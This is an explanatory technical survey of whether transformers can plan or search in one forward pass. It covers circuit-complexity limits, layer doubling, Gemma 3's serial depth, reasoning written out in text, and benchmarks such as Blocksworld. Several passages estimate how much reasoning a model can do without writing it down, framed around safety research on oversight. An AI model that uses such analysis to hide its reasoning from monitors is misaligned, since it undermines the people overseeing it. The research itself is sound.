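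Reinforcement learning would also change the feedback. The model would have to write the first node itself and would earn a reward only if its path reached the goal, so copying the later nodes would not be enough. But if the model writes only the path, a reward provides no more information about the hidden lookups than the correct first node does, and training on that node alone failed. Reinforcement learning looks more promising if the model is allowed to write other tokens first, since it could then write the path backwards before answering.

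### Learning to search from examples

In the main task of *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, a six-layer transformer is given a graph, a start and a goal, and learns almost perfectly to output the next node on the way. This seems to contradict the path-star result, because the task provides no later nodes to copy and so resembles the test in which GPT-2 Large was trained on the first node alone and stayed at chance.

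The difference came from the training graphs. The researchers measured each graph's difficulty by its look-ahead, roughly the number of steps one has to search from the start to tell which way the goal lies. Graphs with random edges seldom need a look-ahead of more than one or two, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to search further. The researchers then built "balanced" graphs, in which every look-ahead was equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't work. A network trained on these was nearly perfect on balanced, random and star-shaped graphs. When the training graphs had look-aheads of up to 12, the network could also handle 13 and 14, but no higher.

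Frydenlund attributes the contrast with Bachmann and Nagarajan's result to this variety, arguing that graphs that need a short search prepare the network for those that need a long one.

The networks struggled with larger graphs even when the training data was ideal, and making the networks bigger didn't fix this. With eight layers and 236 million examples, the share of training runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. The researchers also had networks search in written steps, backing out of dead ends. This needed only a few layers, but the networks still struggled with larger graphs. In the main experiments, each position could draw on later positions, which isn't the case in a language model. A version that couldn't do this had the same trouble with larger graphs.

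Later work has done more to explain this difficulty than to remove it. Frydenlund found it again in ordinary language-model transformers on star graphs. Written steps also bring another problem, since some are easier to learn than others. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) describes networks trained from scratch on shortest-path puzzles with worked solutions. All the solutions were correct, but the networks learned the inefficient ones more readily.

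### A map stored in the weights

In all these experiments, each prompt contains a new graph. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a single graph, which the network has to learn from example paths. The paper treats planning as path-finding because many tasks, from proving a theorem to calling a series of software tools, consist of moving between states until a goal is reached. Each training text gives a start, a goal and a path between them, and the network is then tested on new pairs of start and goal.

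To choose the next node k from the current node i on the way to a goal t, it is enough to know two things: whether an edge leads from i to k (adjacency), and whether some path leads from k to t (reachability). Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single layer can store both tables for a whole graph and combine them. In the simplified network they analysed, the probability of k is proportional to

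exp(W(i, k) + V(t, k)),

where W stores adjacency and V stores reachability.

Training fills in W for every edge that occurs in the examples. It fills in V only for nodes that appear in the examples on the way to a particular goal. Suppose the examples include the paths A → B → C and C → D → E, and that A also has an edge to X, which doesn't lead to E. A person who knew both paths would join them to get from A to E. But no training path to E passes through B, so training lowers V(E, B) just as it lowers V(E, X), and gives the network no basis for choosing B over X.

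Experiments with full transformers on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes agreed with this analysis. Wang and colleagues inspected one-layer networks and found that they stored the edges accurately, along with the reachability shown directly in the training paths. For connections that the network could only have inferred by joining paths, the stored values were almost the same as for connections that don't exist. In most cases, accuracy was much lower on pairs that required joining paths, even in networks with six layers.

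Wang and colleagues then tested transformers on Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks. They treated the 73 possible arrangements of four blocks as the nodes of a graph. Transformers trained on 80% of the start-goal pairs reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest. The experiment confirms what the network stores, but it doesn't test the failure to join known paths, because none of the test pairs required that.

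Next-token training taught these networks to choose each step according to the goal. But they do this by looking up which neighbours have appeared on paths to that goal, which is more like consulting a table of routes than finding a route. Wang and colleagues suggest that more varied paths, a different objective or a changed architecture might help. Their results don't show which of these is necessary.

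### From small networks to large pretrained ones

Training on ordinary text doesn't by itself prevent the path-star failure, since GPT-2 Large was trained on it and still scored at chance. But GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards, and Bachmann and Nagarajan allow that a model which had already seen path-finding worked out step by step might learn the task quickly. Frydenlund warns against using graph search as a stand-in for search in general. The nodes in the graph are meaningless numbers, whereas the meanings of words often suggest how the words are related.

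Ordinary text probably contains problems of many lengths, so the easy ones can prepare a model for the harder ones. The original path-star data didn't allow this. But if text resembles the random graphs, problems that need a long look-ahead are rare in it, and large models should look a little way ahead in many more tasks than they look far ahead.

The available measurements are consistent with this expectation but don't prove it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict the upcoming tokens of a model's written reasoning from its activations. For each of the next two tokens, the true token was among the five best guesses more than half the time. Accuracy declined for later tokens, except in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. Those exceptions, like the list of even numbers, are weak evidence of long-range planning.

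Hanna and Ameisen found something similar to the path-star failure in pretrained models. Given the right article, even small models usually supply the expected noun, much as the path-star models can follow an arm once they have its first node. But small models are poor at planning for the noun when they choose the article. This planning improves with scale, whereas neither more data nor a larger network helped ordinary training on the two-armed graphs of Huang and colleagues. The complete failure on star graphs therefore doesn't carry over to large models, although a milder form of it may.

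Anthropic's findings on how Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes show that a large trained model can look ahead, but the model may not have learned this from next-token training alone, because developers also train such assistants in other ways.

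## The fixed number of layers

Ordinary training changes a network's weights but not its number of layers. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind, has 62 layers, and it uses the same 62 to choose the next word of a greeting and the first move of a long plan. Theorists have proved limits on what a network with a fixed number of layers can compute in one forward pass. Unlike the results on training, these limits hold for every setting of the weights. Most of the proofs translate the network into a Boolean circuit.

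### Circuits with threshold gates

A Boolean circuit consists of gates that each read some bits and output one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. Gates can feed other gates, but never in a loop. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with enough hardware.

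A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a general method corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each input length n. TC⁰ is the class of problems that a family can solve if its depth is the same for every n, its size grows no faster than some power of n, and it uses only AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs, counts how many are 1, and compares the count with a set number, as in "at least 3". Theorists usually also require the family to be uniform, which means that a simple program can write out the circuit for any n. Without this requirement, the wiring could encode answers to problems that no program can solve.

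Parity, the task that Minsky and Papert's perceptrons could not do, is easy for such circuits. To check whether an odd number of five bits are 1, a circuit can use two threshold gates for each of the counts 1, 3 and 5, one for "at least this many" and one for "at most this many". An AND gate joins each pair and outputs 1 if the count is exact, and an OR gate outputs 1 if any AND gate does. The circuit has ten gates and a depth of three. For a million bits it needs about 1.5 million gates, but its depth is still three. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that without threshold gates, parity takes either more depth or an enormous number of gates.

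### The theorem of Merrill and Sabharwal

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a uniform TC⁰ family can simulate one forward pass of any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided that the network's numbers are not too precise. If the input has n tokens, each value in the network may have at most c · log n bits, where c is a constant. For a transformer with d layers, the depth of the circuit is then

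3 + (9 + 2a) · d,

where a is the depth of a circuit that adds n such numbers. Threshold gates can do this addition at the same depth for every n, so a longer text makes the circuit larger but not deeper.

The proof builds the circuit layer by layer. A number with c · log n bits can take at most nᶜ values. A table of an operation's result for each value therefore has polynomial size, and a circuit of depth three can look up the result. In each layer, such tables are used to compare positions, weight what each position contributes, and carry out whatever a position computes on its own. Attention also adds up numbers from all n positions twice, which accounts for the term 2a.

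*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) lets the precision grow with the length of the text, because fixed precision would make the model artificially weak. To average over n positions, a network gives each of them a weight of 1/n. With a fixed number of bits, that weight rounds to zero once the text is long enough, so the network can't attend evenly to all of it. Real transformers have enough precision for the lengths they handle in practice. Some early papers instead assumed infinite precision and proved that transformers can then compute anything a computer can. The limit doesn't depend much on the exact choice between these extremes. Chiang (2024) proved in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* that it still holds if the number of bits grows as a power of n.

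Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to transformers' ability to process all positions in parallel, which makes them fast to train. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

The theorem concerns exact answers on inputs of every length, so a particular transformer may still solve every instance up to some size. It also covers only a single forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their setup excludes models that take their own earlier output as input, as happens when a model writes out its reasoning.

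### Limits that depend on a conjecture

The theorem shows that a forward pass can solve only problems that a TC⁰ circuit family can solve. To conclude that a forward pass cannot solve a particular problem, theorists must also show that no TC⁰ family solves it, which they can rarely do without an unproved assumption.

The usual assumption is that TC⁰ does not contain all of P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. One example is checking whether a long list of simple if-then rules is consistent. If a TC⁰ family solved one P-complete problem, TC⁰ would contain all of P. Almost no theorist believes this, but nobody has disproved it. Nobody has even shown that TC⁰ does not contain all of NP, the larger class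 that includes the best-known scheduling and logic problems.

Graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another, is complete for a class of problems that take very little memory to solve. Most theorists believe that this class, too, contains problems outside TC⁰.

A few limits have been proved without relying on a conjecture. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum, over every way of matching rows with columns, of the product of the matched entries. Mathematicians have proved that computing it lies outside a strictly uniform version of TC⁰, and *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports that Merrill and Sabharwal later tightened their theorem to that version. So no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute the permanent for tables of every size in one pass. No one knows how to compute it efficiently on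 an ordinary computer either.

### Do parity and addition lie outside TC⁰?

Writers on language models sometimes claim much more than the theorem shows. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) correctly places transformers that answer without written reasoning in TC⁰, but then says that this makes them "incapable of performing even simple arithmetic functions such as parity, addition, or comparison" on inputs of unlimited length. The ten-gate circuit above refutes this for parity.

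Addition and comparison are easier still and don't need threshold gates. A carry in addition may have to travel through every digit, but a circuit can work out all the carries at once. In binary, a carry enters position i exactly when some lower position j has a 1 in both numbers and every position between j and i has a 1 in at least one of them. The circuit checks every j at the same time and combines the results with an OR gate. To test whether one number is larger than another, a circuit checks all positions at once for one where the first number has a 1, the second has a 0, and all higher digits agree.

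Zhang and colleagues argue that such tasks require depth that grows at least as fast as log n. That is true of parity if every gate has only two inputs, but threshold gates and attention can take in the whole input at once.

Membership in TC⁰ doesn't prove that a transformer can do a task, because the theorem gives only an upper limit. For parity, however, *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives explicit weights for a two-layer transformer that works at any input length. Layer 1 averages the bits, which yields k/n if k of the n bits are 1. Layer 2 uses this average to test whether k is even or odd. The position vectors in this construction depend on the input length, and *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence by adding a third layer.

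The number of layers is therefore a poor explanation for a trained model's failure to count letters. The model may never have learned the method, or the tokens may hide the letters. Zhang and colleagues support the second explanation with experiments on models that write out their reasoning, where dividing the text poorly into tokens can degrade performance by up to 80%.

### Following 16 links in four rounds

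A network with four layers can follow a chain for more than four links by doubling the length of its jumps at each layer.

Suppose each point in a chain of 17, A₀ → A₁ → … → A₁₆, has its own position in the network, which at first holds the name of the next point. In each round, every position looks up the point whose name it holds and copies the name stored there. After one round, A₀ holds A₂, because A₁ held A₂. In the same round, A₂ copies A₄ from A₃, so after the second round A₀ holds A₄.

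| | A₀ holds | A₄ holds | A₈ holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | A₁ | A₅ | A₉ |
| After round 1 | A₂ | A₆ | A₁₀ |
| After round 2 | A₄ | A₈ | A₁₂ |
| After round 3 | A₈ | A₁₂ | A₁₆ |
| After round 4 | A₁₆ | A₁₆ | A₁₆ |

The last point, A₁₆, links to itself. Someone who follows the chain by hand makes 16 lookups in a row. The network makes 17 lookups in parallel in each of four rounds, or 68 altogether. Twenty rounds would be enough for a million links. Attention is well suited to these lookups because the query can be the name that a position holds and the keys can be the names of the points. In a language model, no position can read a later one, so the network needs either the links in a suitable order or extra tokens after them where it can do the lookups.

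Trained transformers can also search more steps ahead than they have layers. The six-layer transformer in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* handled look-aheads of 14 steps.

### Depth that grows with the logarithm

Doubling needs log₂ n rounds for a chain of n links, so it works on chains of any length only if the number of layers can grow with n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer that repeats a block of layers about log₂ n times can solve graph connectivity. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this if the usual conjectures hold.

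In a graph with many branches, a point no longer has a single successor, so the network has to keep track of pairs. Let Bₘ(i, j) be true if some path of at most 2ᵐ links leads from i to j. Then

Bₘ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some point k, both Bₘ(i, k) and Bₘ(k, j) are true.

Each round takes two layers. One checks every triple of points i, k and j, and the other checks whether any k worked. Another 18 layers prepare the input and read off the answer, so the total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

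By the same formula, a transformer with 32 layers could handle a graph of 128 points, and one with 80 layers could handle 2.1 billion, which Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded. The number of layers may allow graphs that large, but the construction also needs n³ filler tokens, one for each triple of points. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. Some attention heads must also be able to read later positions, which attention heads in ordinary language models can't do. The result shows that depth isn't the obstacle, but it doesn't show that any real model could search such a graph.

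Doubling may be close to the best possible method. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to networks of many computers that each have little memory and exchange messages in rounds. In that setting, every known method for connectivity in sparse graphs takes a number of rounds proportional to log n, and theorists conjecture that no method can do better.

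Merrill and Sabharwal also checked whether training finds such solutions. They trained ordinary transformers on lists of rearrangements of five objects, for which the network has to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single one, so doubling works here too. The researchers recorded the longest list on which the best of several training runs was still at least 95% accurate. The results closely fitted the line

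number of layers = 4.8 · log₂(length) − 15.8.

On this line, a model with six layers can handle about 23 rearrangements, and one with 24 layers about 310. Doubling the number of rearrangements takes about five more layers, close to the four in the theoretical construction. Widening the network helped far less. With six layers, doubling the width added only about seven rearrangements. Here, unlike on the star graphs, training came close to what the architecture allows.

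### How hard is planning?

Planning problems fall on both sides of these limits, depending on how uncertain the actions are and how the problem is written down.

If the input lists every state and every action has only one possible outcome, planning amounts to finding a path, and doubling works. If actions have weights, doubling can also find the path with the lowest total weight. The lowest-weight path from i to j in at most 2m steps consists of the lowest-weight path from i to some halfway point k and the lowest-weight path from k to j, each in at most m steps.

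Uncertain outcomes make the problem harder. In a Markov decision process, an action leads to various states with known probabilities, as when a driver in winter can't be sure that a pass will be open. The usual method works backwards from the end. If Vₜ(s) is the value of being in state s with t steps to go, then

Vₜ₊₁(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ(s′) ],

where r is the immediate reward and the sum runs over all states s′ that could come next. An ordinary computer does this easily, one t after another. Skipping ahead is difficult, because the best action now depends on the values of all the states that might follow. To jump over ten steps at once, the computer would need a compact summary of how the values before those steps depend on every possible set of values after them, and nobody knows how to produce one in general.

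Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in Markov decision processes is P-complete. An ordinary computer can therefore solve the problem in polynomial time, but a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve it at every size in one forward pass unless TC⁰ contains all of P, which theorists doubt. Letting the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length wouldn't help either, unless parallel hardware can drastically speed up every problem in P, which theorists also doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this difference as a reason to expect that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one pass.

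Classical planning in its usual form is hard for a different reason. The input describes states by facts that can be true or false, instead of listing them, and gives rules for how actions change those facts. Fifty facts allow about 10¹⁵ states, and the shortest plan can be extremely long. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves. In the early 1990s, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

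Merrill and Sabharwal list AI planning among the problems that transformers can't solve, and this result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. A computer can evaluate a uniform TC⁰ circuit with very little memory, and an older theorem shows that some problems in PSPACE need more. But the result doesn't set transformers apart. People can't solve classical planning in a reasonable time either, and neither can ordinary computers unless P equals PSPACE.

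| Task, for inputs of every size | Ordinary computer | One pass, fixed layers | One pass, layers growing with log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Easy | Possible | Possible |
| Finding whether a path exists | Easy | Impossible, if a standard conjecture holds | Possible |
| Markov decision process with listed states | Easy | Impossible, if a standard conjecture holds | Impossible, if a standard conjecture holds |
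| Classical planning from facts and rules | Infeasible, if a standard conjecture holds | Impossible | Impossible |

Every "impossible" in the table refers to solving all instances exactly. A critic who concludes from the table that transformers can't plan must also assume that planning requires this. People planning a holiday don't meet that standard, and neither do the planning programs that companies use every day, which rely on shortcuts that work for most practical problems.

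### Constant time per token

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, a critic of claims that language models can plan, argues informally from the same fact. Hard problems take longer to solve than easy ones, but a language model takes the same time for each token however hard the problem is. He concludes that it can't be reasoning in any principled way.

A transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, but the time it takes per token grows with the length of the text. At token 10,000, attention has to compare each query with 10,000 keys.

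Even if a system took exactly the same time to answer every question, it could still be searching. A route-finder that works out the shortest routes between all pairs of towns before answering any question takes as long for neighbouring towns as for distant ones, but it has still searched. Similarly, a network that performs four rounds of doubling takes as long to follow two links as 16, because it always does the work that the longest chain would need.

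A better version of the argument is that a search program can run longer when a problem turns out to be hard, but a single forward pass can't. If TC⁰ doesn't contain all of P, then for every transformer there are Markov decision processes that an ordinary computer solves exactly and the transformer gets wrong when it answers in a single pass. For these, it has to fall back on a method that needs less computation, such as a rule of thumb or a remembered case. This version is sound as far as anyone knows. It also suggests that accuracy should fall as problems require more dependent steps, while the response time hardly changes.

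It doesn't show how large those problems are. It also doesn't apply to a model that can write out its reasoning, because such a model spends more time on a harder problem by writing more tokens.

### Counting the steps in Gemma 3

We need numbers for real networks to find out how large a problem has to be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues provide some using opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent operations between two readable outputs. They define it as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. The circuit's gates work on fixed-precision numbers rather than single bits. Each gate combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a simple function to one.

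Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count the operations in the network as its developers wrote it. Adding up d numbers takes log₂ d steps, rounded up, because gates can add pairs of numbers in parallel, then pairs of sums, and so on. An activation vector in Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 entries, so summing them takes 13 steps.

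Of the model's 62 layers, 52 are local layers that attend only to nearby tokens. The longest chain through one of them consists of these parts:

| Part of a local layer | Dependent steps |
|---|---|
| Attention | 75 |
| Four normalisations, which rescale the activation vector | 76 |
| Feedforward part | 32 |
| Two additions to the activation vector | 2 |
| Total | 185 |

The other ten layers attend to the whole text. Their attention includes two sums over all T tokens, so each of these layers takes 165 + 2 log₂ T steps. Converting the input token into a vector and the final vector into probabilities takes another 52. The upper bound is then

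52 · 185 + 10 · (165 + 2 log₂ T) + 52 = 11,322 + 20 log₂ T.

At the maximum length of 128,000 tokens, log₂ T rounds up to 17 and the bound is 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text raises the bound by only 20 steps.

The size of the number depends on what counts as a step. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values. For a standard transformer, they estimate the depth as

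layers · (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17),

where D is the length of the activation vector and both logarithms round up. With the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B, this comes to 5,332, less than half the figure above. The alignment researcher Fabien Roger, whom *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites, counted only about 400 serial operations in a forward pass of GPT-3. In Gemma's case, over 40% of the steps in a local layer belong to normalisations, which nobody would describe as steps of reasoning.

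### Why a bound in the thousands rules out little

An upper bound of 11,662 dependent steps rules out a computation only if every way of doing it takes more steps than that. Even solving a Markov decision process, the standard example of planning that is hard to parallelize, often takes fewer.

For a process with 1,000 states and eight actions, a network that works backwards from the end one stage at a time needs 14 steps per stage: one to multiply probabilities by values, ten to add up the products and the reward, and three to take the maximum over the eight actions. At that rate, 800 stages take 11,200 steps, which is within the bound. They also need about 6.4 billion multiplications, fewer than Gemma 3 27B performs for a single token.

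The bound on depth doesn't exclude a problem with 800 stages, but this doesn't mean that the model could solve one. Its operations come in a fixed order, and it can't use a normalisation as a planning step. If each layer could complete one stage, which is only a guess, 62 layers would complete about 60, already a long plan by human standards.

Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI safety, has asked experts on circuit complexity this question. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, they agreed that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post assumes that he was counting layers rather than single operations.

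The figures are more useful for comparing architectures. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open model that reasons in writing has a depth of more than 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Designs that feed hidden states back into the network could have a much greater depth.

### What models can do without writing

Since the theory leaves so much open, one has to measure what trained models can do in a single pass. On small problems, depth doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites work in which leading language models were almost perfect at connectivity tasks on small graphs.

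*Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, tested models on competition maths problems that they had to answer without any written reasoning. It reports a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes, measured by how long the problems take people. When models can reason in writing, Redwood estimates that the best ones probably have a horizon of several hours on similar hard problems. Writing therefore makes the horizon perhaps 50 or more times longer.

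Three and a half minutes is still a long time to think, but it can't be converted into a number of dependent steps. A person may spend part of that time on two approaches that fail, while a network can pursue several approaches in parallel or recognise a type of problem that was common in its training data. Redwood names its reliance on competition problems as a key limitation. Such problems often have a trick that makes the solution short, so the result may not apply to tasks that require many steps and have no shortcut.

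The prompts also repeated the problem, which can help because no position can use information from later ones. The network processes the opening sentences of the first copy without access to the question, but every position in the second copy can draw on the whole problem. Repetition adds positions but no layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even if the number of extra positions grows as a power of n.

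The number of layers may matter more for multi-hop questions, which chain together several facts. An example is "In which country was the author of *Dracula* born?" If the prompt states both facts, the network can combine them by doubling, as in a chain of links. If the facts are only in its weights, it has to retrieve Bram Stoker first and then his birthplace. To combine the two in advance, it would have to store the birthplace of the author of every book it knows.

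The order of the layers also matters. Suppose the network retrieves "Stoker" in layer 30, but only layer 20 contains the weights that link Stoker to Ireland. Information can't travel from a higher layer to a lower one, so the network can't use that link unless training has put a second copy of it above layer 30. This requirement becomes more demanding with every further fact in the chain. A model that is allowed to write "Bram Stoker" before it answers avoids the problem, because every layer can then use the name.

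Depth does not seem to have been the main constraint so far. Redwood Research estimates that the horizon without written reasoning doubles about every nine months, while Sheffield and colleagues found that open models have hardly become deeper in recent years. The depth of the leading closed models isn't public, so they may have gained some of their ability from extra layers. But unless they have become much deeper than open models, most of the improvement must come from what their layers learn in training.

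## Written reasoning and repeated layers

A model that writes "Bram Stoker" before it names his birthplace uses its layers twice, because the written token goes back in at the bottom. In the notation of the grid of positions and layers, for a network with L layers,

h(t, L) → token t+1 → h(t+1, 0) → … → h(t+1, L).

If a model with L layers writes m tokens before its answer, the longest chain of dependent steps runs through (m + 1) · L layers. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so 100 tokens of reasoning allow a chain of 6,262 layers.

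The lists of rearrangements that Merrill and Sabharwal used show how much writing out intermediate steps helps. Without writing, a six-layer model could handle about 23 rearrangements of five objects. If the model can write the current arrangement after each step, it needs only one token per step, because five objects have only 120 possible arrangements. To produce that token, it looks up the latest arrangement and the next rearrangement on the list and combines them. This takes the same few layers whether the list has 20 items or 20,000.

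### How many tokens a problem needs

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the power of a transformer with a fixed number of layers depends on the number of tokens it may write. For an input of length n, they considered token counts proportional to log n, n, and some power of n.

A logarithmic number adds very little. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model writes c · log₂ n of them, the number of possible reasoning texts is

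V^(c · log₂ n) = n^(c · log₂ V),

which is only a power of n. A circuit can check all these texts at once. For each one, it tests whether the model would really have written every token after the ones before it, and it keeps the text that passes. If the model always takes its most likely token, exactly one text does. The whole computation therefore still fits into TC⁰, the class of constant-depth circuits that bounds a single forward pass.

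Running a transformer's layers another log₂ n times does much more than having it write log₂ n tokens, since the extra repetitions let it solve graph connectivity. Each repetition passes on whole activation vectors at every position, whereas a written token passes on only one choice from the model's vocabulary.

A transformer that writes a number of reasoning tokens proportional to the length of its input can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading the input once, including the list of rearrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof requires a slight change to how the network rescales its vectors. They also showed that, with this many tokens, the model can solve only problems that a program could solve with memory proportional to the length of the input.

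With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. In the proof, the model imitates a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step, one token records the symbol the machine wrote, the direction it moved, and its new internal state. The model can use attention to combine all the moves so far into the machine's current place on the tape, then look up the latest symbol written there.

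Markov decision processes with listed states are in P, so written reasoning removes the obstacle that bounded depth creates for them, but it can require a lot of text. For 1,000 states and 800 stages, working backwards produces 800,000 values. At three tokens per value, writing them all down would take 2.4 million tokens, and Gemma 3 27B accepts 128,000. For classical planning from facts and rules, a polynomial number of tokens isn't enough in general unless P equals PSPACE.

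### Universality and the size of the window

Many papers go further and claim that transformers that write out their reasoning are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a program can. Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that the usual proofs let the model's context window or numerical precision grow with the input. Such a proof describes a series of ever larger models. A deployed model's weights, precision and window length are fixed, and once the text outgrows the window, other software has to choose what the model sees next.

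Cui and colleagues call this software the context manager and show that the power of the whole system depends on it. If the manager replaces old text with a summary of limited length, as coding assistants often do, the system has only a constant amount of memory. It could tell whether a text contains an odd number of ones, for example, but not whether the second half of an arbitrarily long text repeats the first. A different manager slides the window along the text, dropping the first token and adding the new one at the end. The model can then work through the text repeatedly, with memory proportional to the length of the input. More elaborate managers make the system Turing-complete, but that power may come from the manager rather than the transformer, since a manager that can run Python programs makes the system universal whatever the transformer does.

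Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove a limit for single transformers that holds even when they write out their reasoning. A sum such as 1 + 1 + … + 1 has a different answer for every number of ones. In a network with limited precision, position codes eventually repeat and tiny attention shares round to zero, so from some length on it can't get all the sums right. For unlimited precision, they prove that changing one earlier token changes the network's output by at most

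C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C is a constant that depends on the network. As n grows, this shrinks towards zero, so the network can't react to the change with any fixed degree of confidence. By contrast, an agent that combines limited-precision transformers with a memory and simple tools can imitate any Turing machine.

The bound doesn't restrict models at practical input lengths. For two layers, it shrinks 500-fold as the input grows from 1,000 to a million tokens, but with 62 layers, the expression keeps growing until n reaches e⁶¹, or about 3 × 10²⁶ tokens. Both papers are about inputs of unlimited length, and a laptop with a fixed amount of memory isn't universal in that sense either. The papers correct a common overstatement, but they don't show that a model would fail on any planning problem that fits into its context window.

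### Blocksworld under two names

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built PlanBench (Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023) to test whether language models can produce valid plans. Its best-known puzzles come from Blocksworld, where the model has to plan how a robot hand can turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. The hand can lift only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. A program carries out the plan step by step and accepts it only if every action is legal and the last one reaches the goal.

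A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same rules under misleading names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and "is on" becomes "craves". Classical planners, programs that search for plans using the formal rules, perform the same on both versions because they don't use the meanings of the words.

In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati compared ordinary language models with o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before answering. They gave the models 600 puzzles with three to five blocks and showed them no worked example.

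| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary models seem to have relied heavily on familiar words. o1-preview relied on them less, but changing the names still cut its score by almost half. On larger puzzles, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, it solved only about 24% even with the usual names. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per small puzzle, and any plan it returns is guaranteed to be correct.

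### Apple's puzzles and the replies

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, argued that written reasoning only postpones the failure. It tested models on four puzzles that can be enlarged step by step: Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, and a river crossing. On the smallest puzzles, models without written reasoning matched or beat reasoning models. On medium ones, reasoning helped a great deal. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model scored zero. As reasoning models approached that size, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

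Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three objections. The largest Hanoi puzzles need more text than the models could output. The river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, but the models still scored zero for not solving them. Finally, models did well on a 15-disc tower when Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves instead of the moves themselves. Lawsen later said that he began the reply as a joke, with an AI model as co-author, and that it contained mistakes.

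The objection about river crossings is correct, but the one about output length explains only part of the Hanoi results. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. At ten tokens per move, that is over 300,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit of 64,000 in Apple's tests. But ten discs take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which would have fitted within the limit unless the model worked through the moves many times first.

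*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated two of the tests. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when allowed to solve it in stages. But once the researchers removed the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles, models easily solved ones with more than 100 pairs.

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning. A short rule determines every move, so a solver who knows the rule doesn't have to look ahead. The difficulty is applying it without a mistake, about a thousand times for ten discs. A model that can't correct its moves must keep its error rate below 0.07% per move to have an even chance of a flawless ten-disc solution. That is a demanding standard, but no theorem about depth implies that a model will fail to meet it, because each move needs only a little computation and the model can write it down.

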